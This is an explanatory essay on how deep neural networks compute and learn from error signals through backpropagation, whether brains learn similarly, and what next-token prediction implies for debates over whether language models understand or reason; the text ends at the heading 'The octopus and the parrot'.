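# How deep neural networks learn from feedback, where they fail, and what this shows about understanding and reasoning

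## Deep networks and the dispute over whether they understand

A deep neural network is a computer program that passes a list of numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic to produce another list. A training procedure, rather than a person, sets the details of that arithmetic, adjusting them a little at a time until the outputs come close to the targets in the training examples. These networks recognise images, predict the structure of proteins and play Go. Large language models, which are also deep neural networks, write essays, computer code and mathematical arguments.

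Language models have also revived an old philosophical dispute. Some philosophers and computer scientists hold that the models understand at least part of what they write about and sometimes reason about it. Others hold that the way the models learn, or some limit on what they compute, rules this out. The dispute depends partly on technical facts and partly on what "understand" and "reason" mean, and people on both sides often move between the two without explaining how they are connected.

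### How a network computes

The basic unit of a neural network multiplies each input by a separate number, adds the products and a constant, and applies a simple non-linear function to the total. The most common such function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), replaces a negative total with zero and leaves any other total unchanged, so a total z becomes max(0, z). For example, if a unit has multipliers 0.5 and −1 and constant 1, the inputs 2 and 3 give a total of 1 − 3 + 1 = −1, so the unit outputs 0. The inputs 2 and 1 give a total of 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, so it outputs 1. The multipliers and constants, called weights, are the adjustable numbers that determine what the network computes, and large language models have billions of them.

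A layer consists of many such units that all take the same inputs, and its outputs become the inputs of the next layer. Each layer computes σ(Wx + b), where x is the list of inputs, W the table of multipliers, b the list of constants and σ the non-linear function. A network is called deep if it has many layers. Without σ, many layers could compute only what a single layer can, because two weighted sums in a row, W₂(W₁x), equal a single weighted sum with the multipliers W₂W₁.

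The kink at zero in the activation function lets the network's output bend. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) trained a small network on 262,144 points sampled from a smooth landscape with a peak and a crater. The network learned a surface made of many flat pieces, joined at their edges, that together approximate the landscape's curves. He concludes that neural networks are literally "sophisticated curve fitters".

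Modern language models are transformers, a type of network that dates from 2017. A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which a common method splits into "un", "h" and "appiness", each with its own identifying number. The model first replaces each number with a vector, a long list of values learned in training that reflects what the token may mean. The vectors then pass through many blocks of layers. In each block, an operation called attention mixes information from earlier tokens into each token's vector, in proportions that the network computes from the vectors themselves. Ordinary layers of the kind just described then process the result. The vector for "bat" may at first carry features of both the animal and the sports equipment, but if "baseball"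 appeared earlier in the text, the animal features may drop out as the vector passes through the blocks.

The network finally outputs an estimate, for every token in the vocabulary, of the probability that it comes next. To write a sentence, the surrounding software picks a token using these probabilities, adds it to the input and runs the network again. The software may always pick the most likely token, or it may draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities, in which case the same model can give different answers to the same question.

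### Training and use

During training, the network produces an output, a formula gives a number for how wrong the output was (the loss), and backpropagation calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss. The training program then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. In pretraining, the first and longest stage for a language model, the task is to predict the next token of existing text. Later stages use sample instructions and answers, people's ratings, or automatic checks. Lin (2026) emphasises in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that these later stages change the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, contrary to the common picture of a neutral core with a removable filter on top.

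A network's weights normally stay fixed while it is in use. A chatbot can refer to something a user typed ten minutes earlier because that text is still part of its input. It can bring up a conversation from last month because the product built around the model has stored a record and put it back into the input. Lin separates three places where a system may hold information: the weights, the current input, and external stores such as logs and user profiles. Even with fixed weights, a model can improve at a task from examples or instructions in its input, which researchers call in-context learning. Some of the arguments about understanding depend on whether this is learning in any serious sense.

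### The puzzle

According to Freeborn, deep networks provoke two contradictory reactions. People can't see how a network could succeed at some tasks without genuine understanding, or how it could fail at others if it had any.

There is evidence for both reactions. In 2025 language models reached gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, a result that Keller and Eisenmann say surprised the world of mathematics. Yet models of about that time failed on an altered version of a riddle. In the original, a father dies in a car crash and a surgeon declines to operate on the injured boy, who is the surgeon's own son. The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) reports that models still gave this answer when the riddle stated that the parent who died was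 the mother. A newer model may get any given riddle right, but that would not explain why models make such errors alongside such successes.

### What "understand" might mean

The two reactions may rest on different senses of "understand". In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026) sort existing accounts of understanding into two main families. On an ability account, understanding a subject means performing well at it reliably across a suitably wide range of cases. On a model account, it means having the right thing inside, such as a representation of the subject's parts and how they depend on one another, or an algorithm that captures how the subject works.

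They illustrate this with two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP finds the matching entry in a table of measurements. EQUATION computes d = ½gt², where g is the acceleration due to gravity, and ignores air resistance. On one test, LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION gets 76%. A scientist who thinks that understanding is, wholly or partly, a matter of scoring well may rank LOOK-UP higher. A colleague who treats the score as indirect evidence of how a program works inside may rank EQUATION higher, because its formula states how distance depends on time, while the table only lists instances. The two scientists can agree on every fact about the programs and still disagree about which one understands falling objects.

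The accounts agree more closely when the test asks for a time that is missing from the table. EQUATION succeeds and LOOK-UP fails, so an ability account that requires success on new cases also favours EQUATION. Each kind of account still has a difficulty. Defenders of an ability account have to say how far an ability extends beyond the observed cases. For example, a system that predicts falls in a vacuum well might grasp falling objects in general, or only falls in a vacuum. Defenders of a model account have to say which internal structures count, and how to treat a structure that the system doesn't use. Few people would say that someone understands Newton's law of gravitation if they commonly misapplied it, even if a brain scan somehow showed the law encoded in their head.

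Some philosophers add a further condition to either account, such as a suitable history or conscious experience. Under the history condition, a system understands strawberries only if its training connects it with actual strawberries, perhaps through the people who wrote or labelled the data. Others try to combine the two kinds of account. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026), a manuscript from the University of Bern, treats the concept of understanding as a tool for identifying people with robust competence, whom others can trust and learn from. It treats understanding itself as having a mental model that makes prediction possible. Freeborn also requires both an internal model and reliable prediction.

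Chen and colleagues insist that, on any account of understanding, anyone making a claim about it should specify both the system and the subject. The same model can be part of very different systems. Lin cites a language model that could query genetics databases and scored 0.83 on a genomics test, while models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. A conclusion about the model with database access may not apply to the model alone.

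### What "reason" might mean

Definitions of reasoning are no clearer. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) reviews the definitions that language-model researchers use and finds the meaning of the word thoroughly unclear. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) starts by defining reasoning as the ability to draw conclusions and make decisions from available knowledge, which covers both intuitive judgement and manipulating symbols by rules in logic or mathematics. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that the answer to whether language models reason changes if reasoning is simply the function of breaking a problem down, applying logical rules and arriving at a correct conclusion.

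In one testable sense, reasoning means reaching a conclusion through steps that are relevant to it and affect it. Suppose a pupil copies the answer to a long division from a neighbour and then writes out the correct working. This is not reasoning, because the steps are relevant to the answer but did not affect it. Tossing a coin to choose the answer is not reasoning either, because the toss determines the answer but is irrelevant to the sum. Under this definition, the steps can be written or hidden, and the reasoning can be good or bad.

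### The argument from training

Many arguments against understanding or reasoning in language models begin with how engineers build them, and most share a form:

1. The network has feature F, a fact about its training or a limit on what it computes.
2. Understanding (or reasoning) requires X.
3. F excludes X.

So the network does not understand (or reason).

The form is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Keller and Eisenmann quote a short example from David Leslie. He writes that language models "stitch together vectorized symbol strings based on the probabilities of their co-occurrence", and infers that they lack the basic capacities for semantics, among other things. Here F is learning and producing text from the co-occurrence of symbols, and X is a capacity for meaning.

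Premise 1 is an engineering claim, which we can check against the training procedure and the network's design and correct if it is too crude. Premise 2, that understanding language takes a capacity for meaning, is philosophical, as is the question of what that capacity would be. Premise 3 claims that a system that learns from co-occurrence cannot acquire this capacity. Inspecting the training code cannot establish this, and it does not follow from a definition of understanding alone. In the specimen, it appears only as an inference from one clause to the next. It may well be true, but it is a substantial claim about what a certain kind of process can produce, and people usually make it without a separate argument.

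The evidence needed for premise 3 depends on what X is. If X is an ability, tests of behaviour are relevant. If X is an internal model, researchers have to examine the network's internal activity. If X is a kind of history, such as having learned words in conversation with other speakers, premise 3 may follow almost directly from a description of the training, and the main task is then to defend premise 2 by explaining why understanding requires that history. The same questions arise about reasoning. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) calls a model's choice of the next word a "purely statistical" inference, whose results look like human reasoning because the training text contains so much of it. To conclude from this that the model does not reason, a reader must also assume that a statistical process cannot also consist of steps that are relevant to a conclusion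 and affect it.

Grzankowski and colleagues contrast such arguments from exclusion with a more modest kind, which holds that the training makes understanding superfluous as an explanation. On this view, if next-token prediction already accounts for everything a model writes, there is no reason to suppose that the model also understands. Defenders of this argument must show that the two explanations compete, so that accepting one means giving up the other, and that the explanation without understanding is better. They don't need to show that understanding is impossible.

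### Competence and performance

People who credit language models with understanding tend to cite the models' successes, and their opponents cite failures. Both sides have to infer what a system can do from what it did on a test. Cognitive scientists, following the linguist Noam Chomsky, call what a system can do its competence and what it does its performance. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) define both terms so that they apply to machines as well as people. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour matches some standard of success on a task, and competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student can perform well without competence by cheating on an exam, or know the material but panic and perform badly.

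*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) states that a single test result can neither establish a capacity nor prove its absence. A language model may answer correctly because the question, or a near-copy of it, was in its training text, and outsiders can seldom check because developers rarely publish that text. A model may also answer wrongly for reasons unrelated to the capacity being tested. Models had notorious trouble counting the letter "r" in "strawberry", but a model may receive that word as "str", "aw" and "berry", without direct access to the letters. Grzankowski and colleagues compare the error to a limit of perception. They also recall that people who are asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark readily answer "two", although the Ark was Noah's. No one infers that these people cannot reason. Chance also affects the result when the software draws tokens at random,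 because a single answer is then only one of many that the model might have given.

The form of a test question can affect a model's score as much as its content. To find out whether a model tracks English grammar, researchers can ask it which sentence is better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", or they can compare the probabilities it assigns to the two sentences. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) compared more and less demanding formats like these for grammar, word prediction and two kinds of reasoning. Models scored lower on the more demanding format, and the gap was widest for models with fewer weights and less training data. Unequal conditions can also distort comparisons between models and people. Millière and Rathkopf describe a study of deeply nested sentences in which people did better than models,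 but only the people received instructions, practice and feedback. When another researcher added a few worked examples to the models' input, the models did as well as the people or better.

A defender of a model could abuse the distinction by blaming every failure on the test. Millière and Rathkopf accept that excuse in the grammar case only if the extra demand actually lowers performance and is independent of the capacity in question. Researchers can check whether the demand lowers performance by removing it and running the test again. As failures accumulate on tests without such a demand, the excuse becomes less plausible, and it becomes less likely that the capacity explains the model's successes.

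## How an error signal changes a network's weights

Nearly all deep networks get their weights by repeating one step many times. Each step adjusts the weights slightly to try to lower the loss. The arithmetic is simple enough to work through by hand for a network with two weights.

### One training step

A simple example is a network with one input, one hidden unit, one output and no constants. The hidden unit multiplies the input x by a weight w₁ and applies the ReLU function to get the hidden value h. The output y is h times a second weight, w₂. Both weights start at 0.5, and the training example has input 2 and target 1.

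In the forward pass, the hidden unit's total is 0.5 × 2 = 1, ReLU leaves it at 1, and the output is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The loss is half the squared error, so L = ½(0.5 − 1)² = 0.125.

The backward pass finds the gradient, the list of how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly. It relies on the chain rule of calculus: if a affects b and b affects c, the rate at which c changes with a is the product of the two separate rates. The calculation starts from the output, where the rate is simply the output minus the target:

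- ∂L/∂y = 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. Raising the output a little would lower the loss by half as much.
- ∂L/∂w₂ = −0.5 × h = −0.5 × 1 = −0.5, because the output changes by h for each unit of change in w₂.
- ∂L/∂h = −0.5 × w₂ = −0.5 × 0.5 = −0.25, because the output changes by w₂ for each unit of change in h.
- ∂L/∂w₁ = −0.25 × 1 × 2 = −0.5. The 1 is the slope of ReLU for a positive total, and the 2 is the input that w₁ multiplies.

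Finally the program updates the weights by the rule

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient.

With a learning rate of 0.1, each weight becomes 0.5 − 0.1 × (−0.5) = 0.55. On the same input, the network now gives h = 1.1 and y = 0.605, and the loss falls to about 0.078. A second step brings the output to about 0.704 and the loss to about 0.044. Repeatedly moving the weights against the gradient is called gradient descent. Backpropagation is, strictly, only the method for calculating the gradient, though many people use the word for the whole procedure.

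The learning rate has to be small because the gradient describes how the loss responds only to small changes in the weights. With a learning rate of 1, both weights would increase to 1, the output would overshoot to 2, and the loss would rise to 0.5, four times its starting value.

An error can also produce no learning. Suppose the input is −2 and the target is still 1. The hidden unit's total is −1, ReLU turns it into 0, and the output is 0. This output is wrong, but both gradients are zero because w₂ multiplies a zero and the slope of ReLU is zero for negative totals. In a large network, other units will usually be active on the same example, so some weights still change.

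### Batches and billions of weights

Different examples can require opposite changes to the weights. If the training data also pair the input 1 with the target 0, the original network's output of 0.25 is too high for this example, and both gradients are +0.125. The program can average the two examples' gradients, which gives −0.1875, and move both weights up to about 0.519 instead of 0.55. In practice, it averages over a batch of examples drawn at random from the training data. Song, Millidge and colleagues (2024) point out in *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation* that backpropagation relies heavily on this averaging because updates from single examples are erratic.

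Backpropagation calculates the gradients for all the weights together by reusing intermediate results. Nudging each weight separately and rerunning the network to see how the loss changed would take a billion extra runs per training step for a network with a billion weights. For each unit, backpropagation calculates δ, the rate at which the loss changes with that unit's weighted total. It works backward one layer at a time. To get a hidden unit's δ, it takes the δ of every unit in the next layer that the hidden unit feeds, multiplies each by the weight of the connection, adds the products, and multiplies the sum by the slope of the hidden unit's activation function. The gradient for a weight is the δ of the unit it leads into times the value the weight multiplies. In the example, the hidden unit's δ is −0.25 and the input is 2, which again gives −0.5.

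The backward pass takes roughly twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, however many weights there are. It also needs extra memory, because the program must keep the values from the forward pass until it has used them. Most of the work is multiplying tables of numbers, which graphics processors do quickly. The backward pass works the same way for a language model, where the output is a list of probabilities and the loss depends on the probability given to the actual next token. Many training programs also adjust the size of each weight's step using a running record of its past gradients.

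### What the signal contains

At the end of the backward pass, the program has one number for each weight. Its sign gives the direction to move the weight, and its size, together with the learning rate, determines how far. The signal contains only these numbers, with no explanation of why the target was right and no rule for reaching it.

The example with input 2 and target 1 fits several rules, such as "halve the input", "subtract one" and "always output 1". If training continues on that example alone, the small network will learn to halve every positive input, because its design only lets it multiply a positive input by a fixed number, w₁w₂. The design rules out the other two rules, and the error signal brings w₁w₂ to 0.5. Any positive pair of weights with that product fits equally well, so the error signal doesn't determine the individual weights. A large network can represent vastly more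 rules that fit its training data, and experiments are needed to find out which one it learns.

The target and the loss formula also stay outside the network, in the training program, and the network's only input is the 2. A network can still follow a rule that it never received. The small network received two numerical corrections per step and ended up halving its input. Every network trained this way receives only numerical corrections, including those that compute something simple and general.

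### Credit assignment

A training example gives the correct output but not the correct values for the hidden units. If a network with fifty layers labels a photograph of a dog as a cat, the error could come from any layer, and it usually comes from many of them together. The credit assignment problem is the problem of working out which components contributed to an error, and so which to change.

One crude solution is to change all the weights at random and keep the changes if the loss falls. But the loss reflects the combined effect of all the changes, so it gives very little information about any one of them, and even less as the number of weights grows. Backpropagation instead computes a separate value for every unit. The hidden unit in the worked example has no target, but its value is −0.25, which means its output was too low and a small increase would reduce the loss by a quarter of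 that increase.

This notion of responsibility is limited because each entry in the gradient describes the effect of a small change to one weight while the others stay fixed, but the program changes all the weights at once. In the example, based on the gradient, the loss should fall by 0.05 after the first step, but it actually falls by about 0.047. Song and colleagues show that in deeper networks, changes in one layer can interfere with changes in another, so the output doesn't move straight toward the target.

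### History

Several people discovered the method independently. In 1962 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt wrote of "back-propagating error correction", but his units could output only fixed levels such as 0 or 1. Such a step function is flat everywhere except at the jump, so it has no useful slope for the chain rule. In 1976 the mathematician Seppo Linnainmaa published the efficient backward calculation in its general form, in a paper about how rounding errors build up in a computation. Paul Werbos worked on the idea as a doctoral student in the early 1970s, repeatedly had trouble publishing it, and in 1982 applied it to multi-layer networks in the way that became standard.

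David Rumelhart developed backpropagation independently at about the same time. His 1986 paper in *Nature* with Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made the method widely known and showed that hidden units could learn to represent useful features that nobody had specified. By 1989 researchers had used backpropagation to train networks to pronounce written English and read handwritten postcodes. An early objection was that gradient descent might stop at weights where every small change increases the error, even though much better weights exist elsewhere. This can happen in theory, but it has been less of a problem in practice than many people expected. Cheap, fast graphics processors were a large part of why the method returned to favour in the 2010s.

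### Could a brain learn this way?

Artificial networks were inspired by neurons, and brains also learn partly by changing the strength of connections, called synapses. But a brain would have trouble carrying out backpropagation as a computer does. To calculate −0.25 for the hidden unit, the program multiplied the output error by w₂, the same weight it had used in the forward pass. Synapses transmit in one direction, so a brain would need a second connection running backwards and some way to keep the two equally strong. The program also works in separate phases. It finishes the forward pass, holds the units' values fixed while it calculates the errors, and then changes the weights, whereas an animal's senses keep supplying input while it learns.

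Another objection is that a synapse can use only the information available locally. *An Approximation of the Error Backpropagation Algorithm in a Predictive Coding Network* describes how a computer calculates each weight change from the activities and weights of many units, often ones not connected to the synapse being changed.

Researchers have looked for procedures that achieve something similar within these limits. Feedback connections don't seem to need to match the forward ones exactly, since networks can learn to some extent even when the error travels back through fixed random weights. Bartunov, Santoro and colleagues tested this method and a related one in *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures* (2018). Many versions did well on handwritten digits but significantly worse than backpropagation on harder sets of photographs. Timothy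 Lillicrap and colleagues argued in 2020 that feedback connections in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, may work by changing neurons' activity. This change could then serve as a local substitute for each neuron's error.

Song and colleagues go further and suggest that the brain reverses the order used in backpropagation, where the weights change first and the network's activity is different the next time it runs. In their proposal, called prospective configuration, activity throughout the network first settles into a pattern that fits the correct output better, and the synapses then change to make that pattern more likely.

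They illustrate the difference with a bear that sees a river and expects both to hear water and to smell salmon. One day it smells the salmon but hears nothing, perhaps because of an ear injury. In an invented numerical version, a hidden unit with value 1 feeds two outputs, sound and smell, and the weights into and out of the hidden unit are all 1. The target is 0 for sound and 1 for smell. With a learning rate of 0.2, backpropagation lowers the weight to the sound output and the weight into the hidden unit to 0.8 each. The expectation of sound falls to 0.64, as it should, but the expectation of smell also falls, to 0.8, although it was correct.

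Under prospective configuration, the hidden value first settles at ⅔, which minimizes the sum of squared mismatches across the network. The smell output would be too low at that level, so the smell weight increases while the other two weights decrease. With a learning rate chosen to lower the expected sound by about the same amount, to 0.65, the expected smell falls only to 0.93.

In simulations by Song and colleagues, networks that learned by prospective configuration did better than networks trained by backpropagation when they had to update after every example, learn from few examples or adapt to changing tasks. They also reproduced a result from an experiment in which people moved a stick while a force pushed it one way if the background was blue and the other way if it was red. When the force from the blue trials later occurred with the red background, people's response to blue changed,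 even though they had not seen blue in the meantime. Backpropagation can't produce this effect in Song and colleagues' small network. A weight's gradient is proportional to the activity it multiplies, so the weights from an inactive "blue" unit don't change. In prospective configuration, the familiar force first reactivates that unit, so the weights from it can change.

All of this evidence comes from simulations. A small network matched people's behaviour after the researchers tuned each method's learning rate, and other mechanisms might match it too. The settling phase also takes a lot of computation on ordinary computers.

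### Error signals in the cortex

These proposals are hard to test in animals because nobody knows how a given neuron contributes to a given behaviour, or therefore what its error signal should be. Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, avoided this problem by setting the contributions themselves. They chose two groups of four or five neurons in a mouse's cortex and connected them to a display. Activity in one group turned a striped pattern towards a target angle, activity in the other turned it away, and the mouse got a reward when the pattern reached the target.

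As six mice learned the task, the researchers compared activity near each neuron's cell body with activity in its distant dendrites, the branches where feedback from other areas is thought to arrive. When the pattern was moving towards the target, dendritic activity was relatively strong in the helpful neurons and relatively weak in the unhelpful ones. This reversed when the pattern was moving away. Switching on inhibitory cells that act on the dendrites removed these opposing signals and disrupted learning.

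The result counts against the idea that cortex learns only from a single broadcast signal, such as dopamine released to large groups of neurons alike. According to the team's department, MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, *Nature* published the study in February 2026, and Mark Harnett, who led it, called it the first biological evidence of neuron-specific instructive signals in cortex. The study is weaker evidence for backpropagation in particular, because other methods, including some of the biological alternatives, also give each neuron its own signal. The dendritic activity also followed changes in the error, whereas classical backpropagation uses the error itself. Francioni and colleagues do not settle how much the signals change synapses and how much they help control the task from moment to moment. The inhibitory cells also made the recorded neurons less active overall, so the loss of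 the error signal may not be the only reason learning suffered.

A study of mouse frontal cortex makes that open question more pressing. In *Distinct sensorimotor encoding in tuft dendrites and somata*, Scheib, Newman and colleagues (2026) trained mice to lick one of two spouts on cue. They then moved both spouts, so that the tongue movement the mice had learned for the right spout often hit the left one. Such errors rose from 6% to 42% of trials with a cue to lick right. The mice corrected some of these errors with a further movement, and distinct dendritic activity accompanied the corrected errors. Such a signal might help to guide the correction, to drive learning in the neuron, or both.

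Many studies also describe neurons that respond to mismatches between expected and actual sensations. *Differential modulation of positive and negative prediction errors by stimulus variability* cites reports that separate neurons in mouse cortex respond to stimuli that are larger and smaller than expected, and that their responses grow with the size of the deviation. Max, Jaras and colleagues (2026) built a model on such findings in *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits*. One population of simulated neurons represents the input and another represents errors. Both run continuously, without separate phases, and the result approximates backpropagation across many brain areas. The model shows that the objections about timing and local information aren't decisive. It doesn't establish that cortex has this circuit, but Max and colleagues offer predictions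 that could test whether it does.

A neuron could respond to an unexpected sight without receiving the error that backpropagation requires, which reflects that neuron's own contribution to the outcome. Richter, Uran and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-specific predictive processing*, write that it remains largely unknown what kind of surprise these responses represent. Some activity that looks predictive may have a different source. *Intrinsic timing, not temporal prediction, underlies ramping dynamics* attributes one such pattern in mouse cortex to the timing of stimuli. Together, the experiments make it likely that cortex can give different neurons different feedback about performance, but they don't yet establish how that feedback changes synapses.

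### Does the method of learning settle the matter?

People learn by error correction in the broad sense of using the difference between an outcome and a target to do better next time, as the people who moved the stick did. They probably do not learn by backpropagation as a computer carries it out, given the problems of matching weights and separate phases. So the argument that a system that learns by error correction cannot understand, because people do not learn that way, has a false premise unless "error correction" means backpropagation. Even then, the argument also needs the premise that anything that understands must have acquired its understanding by the process people use.

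This premise confuses how a system acquired a capacity with what the capacity is. Suppose an engineer copies the weights of a network trained by backpropagation into a second, untrained network. The two will give the same outputs and have the same internal activity for every input. On an ability account or a model account of understanding, either both networks understand a subject or neither does. Different learning methods could also, in principle, produce the same weights. Song and colleagues note that their kind of network makes the same predictions as an ordinary one when the weights match, although the two learn differently.

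The way a network is trained can still be evidence about what it learns. Gradient descent makes many small changes, each of which helps with the current batch, so one might reasonably suspect that it favours a patchwork of shortcuts over a unified model of a subject. That is a reason to look for a patchwork, inside the network or in its behaviour on new cases, but it doesn't show that there is one. Training didn't produce one in the simple case of the small network that learned to halve its input.

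A defender of the premise might compare understanding to water. People could recognise water long before they knew it was H₂O, yet being H₂O turned out to be essential to it. Some feature of human learning might likewise turn out to be essential to understanding, even though people recognised understanding in each other without knowing about synapses. This is possible, but being H₂O explains why water boils, freezes and dissolves salt as it does. The defender would need to show that the rule for changing synapses explains something about understanding that the finished brain, with its connections as they are, doesn't already explain. The argument would also lose its premise about people if cortex turned out to use a close approximation to backpropagation, even though nothing about language models would have changed. That discovery wouldn't show that language models understand, since backpropagation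 also trains networks that only read postcodes.

The example of the copied weights does not count against accounts of understanding that require a certain history, because the copy and the original have different histories. These accounts usually require contact with the subject matter, such as training that connects a system with actual strawberries. Backpropagation neither provides nor prevents such contact, since the same update rule can train a network on photographs of strawberries, measurements of their sugar content, or text in which people mention them. Whether a network meets this requirement depends on its training examples and on what produced the errors, and most of a language model's examples are text.

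## Learning to predict the next word, and the argument from meaning

Pretraining doesn't need human labels, because the target for each prediction is the next token in the text. A passage of 1,000 tokens gives 999 predictions to score, and a transformer can make all of them in one forward pass. The model learns from its errors in predicting text, and a well-known argument concludes that a system trained this way cannot learn what the text means.

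### The loss for one token

At the end of the forward pass, the network has a score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, so a token i with score zᵢ gets the probability

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …).

The loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0 when p is 1 and rises without limit as p approaches 0.

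Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens and that, after "the cat sat on the", the network gives a probability of 0.7 to "mat", 0.2 to "sofa" and 0.1 to "moon". If the text continues with "sofa", the loss is −ln 0.2, or about 1.61. It would have been about 0.36 for "mat" and 2.30 for "moon".

To find the gradient, it helps to write the loss as minus the score of "sofa", plus the logarithm of the total exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + exp(z₃). Raising any score increases the logarithm at a rate equal to that token's probability. Raising the score of "sofa" also lowers the loss directly, at a rate of 1. The gradients on the three scores are therefore:

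- "mat": +0.7
- "sofa": 0.2 − 1 = −0.8
- "moon": +0.1

If the program could change the scores directly, one step against these gradients with a learning rate of 0.5 would change the probabilities to about 0.56, 0.34 and 0.11 and reduce the loss to 1.09. But the program can only change the weights, so backpropagation carries the three gradients back through the layers.

Now suppose that, over many passages like this one, "mat" really does follow 70% of the time, "sofa" 20% and "moon" 10%. The gradient on the score of "mat" is −0.3 in 70% of cases and +0.7 in the other 30%, which averages to zero, and the gradients on the other two scores also average to zero. The loss still averages 0.80, but training can't lower it further, because the best possible predictor of text matches the frequencies in the text.

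### What a lower loss rewards

Older language models estimated those frequencies by counting how often each word had followed the last few words. Schüle (2024) points out in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* that a vocabulary of 100,000 words allows 10⁵⁰ different sequences of ten words, so almost every long context is new. This limited the counting models, which typically looked back only about three words. To predict well after a new context, a network has to use something that the context has in common with others.

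Grammar helps a network predict the next word. After "The keys to the old cabinet in the hall", the word "are" is more likely than "is", and a network will predict this reliably only if it tracks "keys" past two singular nouns. Facts also help, since "Paris" is a likely continuation of a question about the capital of France. Schüle adds the example of a request to translate "sea otter" into French, where predicting the next words well amounts to translating. Arithmetic helps a network predict what follows "347 + 285 =". There are about 81 trillion ordered pairs of seven-digit numbers, far too many for people to have written out all their sums, so a network with some procedure for adding would predict unfamiliar sums better than one that had only memorised sums.

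Training favors each of these abilities only to the extent that it improves the average prediction. Sums make up a small part of most text, and a network can lower its loss somewhat by producing a number with the right length and last digit. A general procedure would lower the loss further, but that doesn't guarantee that gradient descent will find one.

Training rewards a network for predicting common errors as well as common truths. If "Sydney" appears as the answer in 30% of the passages that name the capital of Australia, the loss is lowest when the network gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.3, and training would penalise it for being certain of "Canberra". But the mistake is rarer in atlases than in casual conversation, and a network can lower its loss further by learning this difference. Training can therefore reward a network for distinguishing the right answer from the wrong one, and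 then for giving the wrong one wherever people usually do. This is one reason chatbots produce fluent falsehoods.

### Traces of the objective

If pretraining fits a network to the frequencies in text, those frequencies might affect its performance even on tasks where they should be irrelevant. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested this on tasks with a fixed rule and one right answer, such as decoding rot-13, a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places in the alphabet. They took sentences from a news site, then made a less probable set by replacing some words with unlikely ones of the same length, and the least probable set by also shuffling the words.

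GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, decoded 51% of the original sentences correctly but only 13% of the least probable ones. When it reversed the order of a list of words, it scored 97% if the result was a probable sentence and 53% if it was improbable. Its errors often turned an odd sentence into a sensible one. In one test, the correct answer ended with "a bridge of their owl", but GPT-4 wrote "own" instead of "owl".

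McCoy and colleagues explain the effect with Bayes' rule, by which the probability of an output given an input is proportional to

P(input | output) × P(output).

If a network had learned the cipher perfectly, the first factor would be zero for every output except the right one, so the second would make no difference. Trained networks are rarely that exact. Suppose that the coded letters fit "owl" 100 times better than "own", but that "own" is 10,000 times as likely as "owl" after "a bridge of their". Then "own" comes out 100 times as likely as "owl" overall. McCoy and colleagues use the two factors to explain the pattern of errors, and do not claim that the network calculates them separately.

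GPT-4 also did worse on rare versions of familiar tasks. It formed 76% of acronyms correctly when using the first letters of a list of words, but 3% when using the second letters. It sorted words correctly into alphabetical order 80% of the time and into reverse alphabetical order 32% of the time. The difficulty of reversing an order is an unlikely explanation, since GPT-4 scored 82% when sorting numbers in ascending order and 80% in descending order, and text mentions those two orders about equally often. Difficulty identifying the letters inside tokens is also an unlikely explanation, since GPT-4 correctly spelled 99.9% of 1,000 single-token words.

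These scores come from a 2023 model that answered without writing out any steps. OpenAI's o1, released in preview in 2024, writes a chain of thought before it answers, and its training included reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, found that o1 did much better, especially on the rare versions of tasks. Still, its accuracy on ciphers ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. On acronyms it scored 100% with first letters and 99.9% with second letters, but it used far more tokens for the second letters. When the team made the tasks harder, for example by asking it to sort words that all began with "i", o1 was again more accurate on common tasks than on rare ones.

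Later work points the same way, with some complications. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) reports that two other reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, often doubted their own decoding of a cipher because the result "does not make sense in English". *Strategy-Induct* (2026) describes a method for generating better instructions. The method helped more with uncommon shifts than with common ones, although it made GPT-4o worse. Where better instructions close part of the gap, that part reflected poor performance rather than missing competence.

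The newest result isolates the preference for common answers. In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) gave three small models random strings of letters and measured the probability they assigned to each of the 26 possible shifts. No shift fits a random string better than any other, yet every model favoured some shifts. One strongly preferred a single shift, perhaps because the traditional Caesar cipher uses a shift of 3. The experiment measures this bias and doesn't test how well the models decode. Larger current models can avoid the problem by writing and running a short program that handles any shift exactly.

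A person who can decode one shift by counting letters can decode any other the same way. GPT-4's results are therefore good evidence that it was not applying such a general rule when it answered directly, but they are not good evidence that it ignored what the sentences meant. Shifting each letter mechanically would have produced "owl". To write "own", a system has to be sensitive to which sentences people are likely to write, and that depends heavily on which ones make sense.

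### The octopus and the parrot

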